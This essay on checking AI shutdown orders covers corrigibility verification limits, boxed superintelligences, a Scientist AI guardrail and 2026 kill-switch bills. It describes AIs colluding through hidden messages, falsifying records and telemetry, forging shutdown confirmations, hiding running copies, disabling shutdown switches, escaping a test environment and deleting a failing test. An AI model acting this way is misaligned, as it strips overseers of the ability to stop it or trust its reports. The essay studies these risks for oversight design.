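No program can check every possible AI against a specification, even a perfect one. Nayebi (2025) proved this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* for agents that an attacker may have modified. He first designed an AI that would be corrigible if nobody interfered with it. It has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on the scores give deference priority in every conflict.

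Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, and that truthfulness and caution have weights of 50 and 45. The AI could gain at most 2 × 50 + 45 + 20 = 165 on these three scores by acting without waiting for permission. If deference has a weight of 90, acting without permission moves that score from +1 to −1 and loses 180, so the AI waits. Nayebi also proved that small errors in learning the scores cause only a small chance of a violation. He says the remaining problem is training the scores on data that covers enough situations. That would be difficult for a steward that met situations nobody had ever seen.

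An attacker could replace all these scores. Nayebi proved that no method can determine, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. He did so by connecting the question to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this in every case. The connection works roughly like this:

1. Suppose a perfect checker of agents existed.
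2. Take any program, and build an agent that runs it in the background while behaving perfectly.
3. Have the agent disable its off switch if the program ever finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the agent would now reveal whether the program finishes. Since no program can always determine this, the perfect checker can't exist.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes another limit, which more computing power wouldn't remove. For any fixed formal system, some individual cases contain more information than it can handle. A sound checker never certifies a false claim, so it would instead fail to certify some safe systems.

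These results rule out a checker that works for every agent. Engineers can still design a particular program to be easy to check, which is the reason to keep a verifier small. Nayebi also found that when the check covers only a limited period, a checker can estimate the chance of a violation in a reasonable time from random samples. The agent's owner can then prove the result without revealing the agent's private details.

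This result would suit a system in which officials certify a steward for one week at a time and renew the permit only after a new check. But they would need an exact copy of the steward and a realistic model of the world around it, and running hospitals and power grids for a week takes an enormous number of steps. A steward could also spend the week preparing for something it would do on the eighth day.

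### Superintelligences in separate boxes

If people can't fully check a steward, perhaps other equally capable AIs could. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes putting several very different superintelligences in sealed boxes, unable to talk to people or directly to one another. Each would modify itself until it was aligned, meaning roughly that it wanted what people want, and then submit a proof of this for the others to judge.

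The AIs would have only a recorded channel for submissions. Through it they could offer proofs, request changes to themselves, judge other AIs' proofs and requests, and report hidden messages. None could see the others' judgments. An AI would gain reputation by judging correctly. It would get out only if it had a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs had accepted its proof.

The protocol looks for the largest group of AIs that consistently agree, and treats its majority view as the truth. Humans would not decide which judgments were correct, because Negozio expects that superintelligences could trick them into accepting bad proofs. He compares the method to a professor questioning students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. If two of them are lying and guess at random, they have a one-in-four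 chance of agreeing. Two AIs that answered 20 yes-or-no questions at random would agree on all of them about once in a million tries.

But AIs that wanted to deceive people wouldn't answer at random. They might all follow a simple rule, such as approving every proof that leads to a release, and each could think of it without communicating with the others. They would then form the largest consistent group, and an honest AI that rejected a bad proof would lose reputation. Negozio replies that alignment has endless false definitions and only one true one, so the AIs could naturally converge only on the truth. This seems too optimistic, because they could also converge on a shared interest. They might still fail to cooperate if each feared what a released rival would do.

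Hidden messages are another way to collude. An AI that proved another had hidden a message would gain much reputation, and the sender would be shut down at once. Negozio argues that if no AI detects a message, no AI has received it, so it is harmless. But the intended reader could notice the message and choose not to report it. If someone else reported it, the colluders might be among those who judge whether the report is true. AIs may not even need a plan to help one another, since the models in Potter and colleagues' experiments protected peers without being told to.

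The protocol also assumes that its superintelligences differ greatly from one another, but Negozio leaves open how to achieve this. Today's models learn from much of the same text using similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If this continues, the superintelligences may all overlook the same flaw, and people could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

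The boxes were designed for judging proofs of alignment and would be poorly suited to judging stop orders. To find out whether a minister was under threat, a boxed AI would need news about him, and the people or systems supplying that news would break the isolation that is supposed to prevent collusion.

Officials could keep the AIs permanently boxed and have several of them each search the verifier's code for flaws. An AI that reported a flaw would have to supply a specific forged order that the verifier accepts, which people could test on a spare copy of the verifier. If the copy accepted the order, that would be good evidence of a flaw even if the AI were dishonest. If no AI reported a flaw, people would learn much less, because the AIs might have missed the same flaw or kept quiet about it.

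### An AI without goals

Another approach is to build a checker that has no reason to collude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would treat a written statement as something somebody wrote, which may or may not be true.

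The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Suppose the steward asks for wider powers, and two theories fit its record. On the first, which has a 95% chance of being right, the steward is reliable and the extra powers carry a 0.1% risk of disaster. On the second, the steward has falsified its records and the risk is 40%. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall risk is:

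0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021

That is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would refuse the request. A checker that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

This helps with steering, which signatures and proofs can't detect. A Scientist AI could consider whether the steward had altered the hospital figures even if no official had thought of it. But it needs data that would look different if the steward was lying. After a steward had run a civilization for ten years, most recent records would have passed through its systems, and they might all fit an honest steward and a lying one equally well. The Scientist AI would then have to rely on its starting assumptions. To tell which was true, it would need sources the steward had never touched, such as paper records and independent sensors.

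A Scientist AI with no goals would have no motive to collude, but developers would first have to confirm that it had no goals. A system trained to predict could conceivably develop unintended goals. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answers. Even an honest Scientist AI could share the steward's mistakes if both learned from the same text. If both misunderstood a medicine, for example, they could agree that a harmful plan was safe. A Scientist AI should therefore learn from different data where possible.

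### Matching the checkers to the four questions

The simpler checkers establish that the program that checks signatures and dates is the one people meant to install. None of them examines an order directly, so the table lists them as helping "indirectly".

| Checker | Who sent the order? | Is it unaltered and current? | Was the sender informed and free? | Did the machines stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
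| Diverse double-compiling | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No |
| Proof checker, with a proof of the verifier's code | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No |
| Nayebi's time-limited check of the steward | No | No | No | No, though it can estimate beforehand whether the steward will obey |
| Boxed superintelligences that search for flaws | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No |
| Scientist AI with its own data | An estimate | An estimate | An estimate | An estimate |

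A Scientist AI would be most useful on the third question, which the other checkers can't help answer. For the first two, its estimate adds little to a signature unless somebody may have stolen the key. For the fourth, people can get a better answer by reading a power meter themselves.

How officials should use the verifier's estimate depends on the order. Suppose it puts the chance that a minister is acting under threat at 30%. If he has ordered the steward to stop, the verifier should still carry out the order, since people can restart the machines later. If he has signed an order giving the steward control of the army, 30% is more than enough reason to hold the order until someone has visited him in person.

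## Shutdown laws proposed in 2026 and who confirms compliance

Nobody has built a verifier for an AI steward, but in 2026 American lawmakers proposed rules for stopping the AI systems that companies run today. Officials would order a company to stop a system, and officials or outside auditors would check that the company had complied. The proposals rely on people to do most of this work, as they apparently did in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

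### A stop order handled by a company's staff

Nothing suggests that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 helped check or carry out the order against them. The letter went to Anthropic, whose staff could call the department, ask lawyers whether the order was lawful and decide how broadly to apply it.

After the withdrawal, customers could see, without relying on Anthropic or the government, that the models had stopped answering. They couldn't see whether the models were still running inside the company. That mattered little for an order about access, but it would be the main question if the model itself were the danger.

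The department had to use export controls as the legal basis for the order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, calls this use of an export law awkward and gives it as one of two reasons for a new law. The other is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

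An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
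3. The company acts as soon as practicable. It also preserves the model and its operating records, and warns users where it can.
4. The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
5. The Secretary verifies this through an audit, telemetry (data that the machines send automatically), an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
6. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

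The fifth step is the bill's best protection against a false confirmation because it requires the government to verify the company's claim. But the bill lets the Secretary choose the method, so telemetry from the company's own machines could be enough. The bill also sets no deadline for the check, and the duty to verify begins only when the company confirms compliance. If the company never did, the Secretary could investigate and demand documents but wouldn't have to.

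A company that violated the emergency provisions could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, the larger penalty would be nearly 15 times daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which the company might tolerate for a week or two.

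The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. If an AI quietly disabled the shutdown program, the company might be able to call the failure a technical defect and take a month to repair it.

### Which incidents count

The Secretary could give an emergency order only after one of four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, or interference with one
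- unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The first and third describe an AI that interferes with its own verifier, which few laws have tried to define. The company would have to report any covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so the period would not start if the AI concealed its actions well enough.

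None of these events counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. The exclusion makes sense because researchers such as those at Palisade set out to provoke sabotage, and companies might run fewer such tests if every bad result could bring a shutdown order. But the government could miss the earliest warnings, because the bill doesn't require companies to report what they find in tests.

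The exclusion might cover the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out of the test environment. A government lawyer could argue that the models were no longer in a structured test once they left. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

The bill also probably would not have let the Secretary order the June withdrawal. Lieu's office describes the problem with Anthropic's models as their advanced hacking ability, but an ability is not a covered incident until an AI uses it. The sponsors said their bill addressed the problems behind both events, but as introduced it may not have authorized an order in either case.

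### What the bill leaves out

The bill doesn't specify how a company would know that an order really came from the Secretary. A convincing forgery could cause a false stop, and a company that took a day to check a genuine order might worry about the penalty. The government could reduce both risks by giving each company a public key and a telephone number in advance.

The bill also doesn't require the shutdown mechanism to be out of the AI's reach. A shutdown program on a computer that the AI controls, like the one in Palisade's quiz, could qualify as a "technical capability" under the bill. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, people have already caught models copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable the switch. The bill requires the company to report the subversion of a shutdown mechanism, but not to make it impossible.

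The Secretary could fill some of these gaps through the binding rules on shutdown capability that the bill calls for within 90 days of becoming law, with yearly updates. Those rules might require a separate mechanism or regular tests. But the more detailed shutdown standards, due within 180 days, would be voluntary.

### Other bills in Congress

Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent in September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. A single senator can block such a request, so its failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted. A week later, Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name that would require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

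A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Under the ban, nobody could lawfully appoint a superintelligent steward. The government would need verifiers to find out whether anyone was building a superintelligence, which is a different job from checking orders to shut one down.

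### California's independent verifiers

The House bill has the government check a shutdown after ordering it, while California has considered requiring checks of the kill switch before an emergency. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state officials until November 16 to advise him on several possible changes to the law. One change would require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and have an independent verification organization check "on an ongoing basis" that it works. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

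An independent verification organization is an outside body with the expertise to review AI systems for safety risks. Newsom had signed Senate Bill 813 earlier that month to create a system for certifying these organizations. His order also raised the idea of placing them inside the companies' laboratories for periodic audits. An auditor on site could check that the shutdown switch is wired to the breaker without having to trust whoever wrote the documents.

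The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use its shutdown power when a company refused to contain a system, and that developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut them down. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days.

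How much a demonstration proves depends on what carries out the shutdown. If engineers open a breaker that the AI can't reach, and a meter shows the power falling to zero, that is good evidence that the breaker will work in an emergency. If the shutdown requires the AI's cooperation, the demonstration is another drill, which an unfaithful AI would pass. Ongoing checks are useful even when the breaker is out of the AI's reach, because a company might later connect it to software that the AI can reach, as managers at industrial plants have done with safety controllers.

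None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations.

### Who the auditors depend on

An auditor may be independent of an AI but not of the company that owns it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt could respond to this pressure by describing a slow shutdown as an area for improvement instead of a failure.

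California's advisers recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical skill. They also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. As a hypothetical example, suppose three auditors would miss a faulty shutdown switch 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. A company that knew these rates and wanted an easy audit would hire the third. If the state assigned an auditor at random, a faulty switch would pass 40% of the time on average. If the state also revoked the third auditor's licence, the average would fall to 25%.

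An auditor assigned by the state would also depend on officials for its licence and its next job. If those officials wanted to show that their shutdown system worked, or wanted an excuse to act against a company, the auditor could feel pressure to agree. Publishing the measurements behind each verdict would let others notice a biased one. The House bill, however, exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets but makes the government's check harder for outsiders to examine.

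Auditors also have to be independent of the AI they inspect. If they use the company's AI to read its logs, or rely on the same model in their own offices, that AI could influence the result without pressuring anyone.

### Objections to government shutdown powers

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill does name an official and list the triggering incidents. This partly addresses a concern in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

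But the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very wide. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work, since nobody intended it to pursue that goal. If California passed its own law, a company could also get conflicting orders from two governments about the same model. The House bill doesn't specify whose order would prevail, or who could order a restart.

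A government could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had offended it. Under the House bill, the Secretary must consult two other officials but can issue the order without their agreement. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the same Secretary decides the request, and the request doesn't suspend the order. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

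In the bill's defence, a mistaken stop can usually be reversed, so it makes sense to stop first and argue later. The required report to Congress would also make abuse harder to hide. These arguments are convincing for an outage of a few days but weaker for one that lasts months, and the bill sets no time limit. Congress could make an order lapse after two weeks unless a court renewed it. That would be reasonable protection for companies today, but it would let a steward get itself restarted just by delaying the court.

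TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that build their work around a model could suffer if it suddenly went offline. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. The House bill allows for this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to a backup. A company that could suspend particular accounts might also have complied with the June order without cutting off everyone. However, one of the suggested backups is an earlier version of the same system, which could share the fault that led to the shutdown.

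The German broadcaster DW notes that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Supporters think companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, for example, expects developers with good controls to win more customers. If a company refused, its staff would still control the servers, so officials would have to turn to the owners of data centres and networks. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that had escaped without its company's knowledge might also require several such measures at once. The House bill directs emergency orders only at the company that offers the AI, so the Secretary couldn't give one to an electricity supplier.

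### If the company's own AI handled the order

The House bill doesn't require a human to receive an order, carry it out or write the confirmation. A company might give these jobs to its AI because the AI already manages its servers and drafts its reports to regulators. If an order then targeted that AI, the company could follow every step in the bill while relying on the AI's own confirmation that the order was carried out.

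| Task | Company staff | The AI that the order targets |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order | Telephone the department | Could report a forgery |
| Stop the system | Shut down the servers | Could close the public service and keep a copy running |
| Confirm the shutdown | Sign a statement to the Secretary | Could write a false statement |
| Supply telemetry | Export the records | Could alter the records to match the statement |
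| Report incidents | File within 15 days of learning of one | Could keep the company from learning of one |

An executive who signs a false confirmation risks prosecution, because lying to federal officials is a crime. An AI that gives a false confirmation doesn't face that risk, and the executives who pass it on might sincerely believe it. The company would face the penalties, but it could pay $20 million a day and still have nobody left who knows how to shut the servers down by hand.

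The outcome would then depend on how the Secretary chose to verify the shutdown. If officials compared the confirmation with the telemetry, the two would agree because the AI had produced both. Customers would truthfully report that the service was off, even if the AI was still running. An inspection would be more useful, but only if the inspectors knew where to look. If the company used 100 sites and the AI was still running at one of them, inspectors who visited ten at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If they took the list of sites from the AI, it could leave that one out, and they would have no chance. They could get a better list from the electricity suppliers' bills, as long as the AI didn't run the suppliers too.
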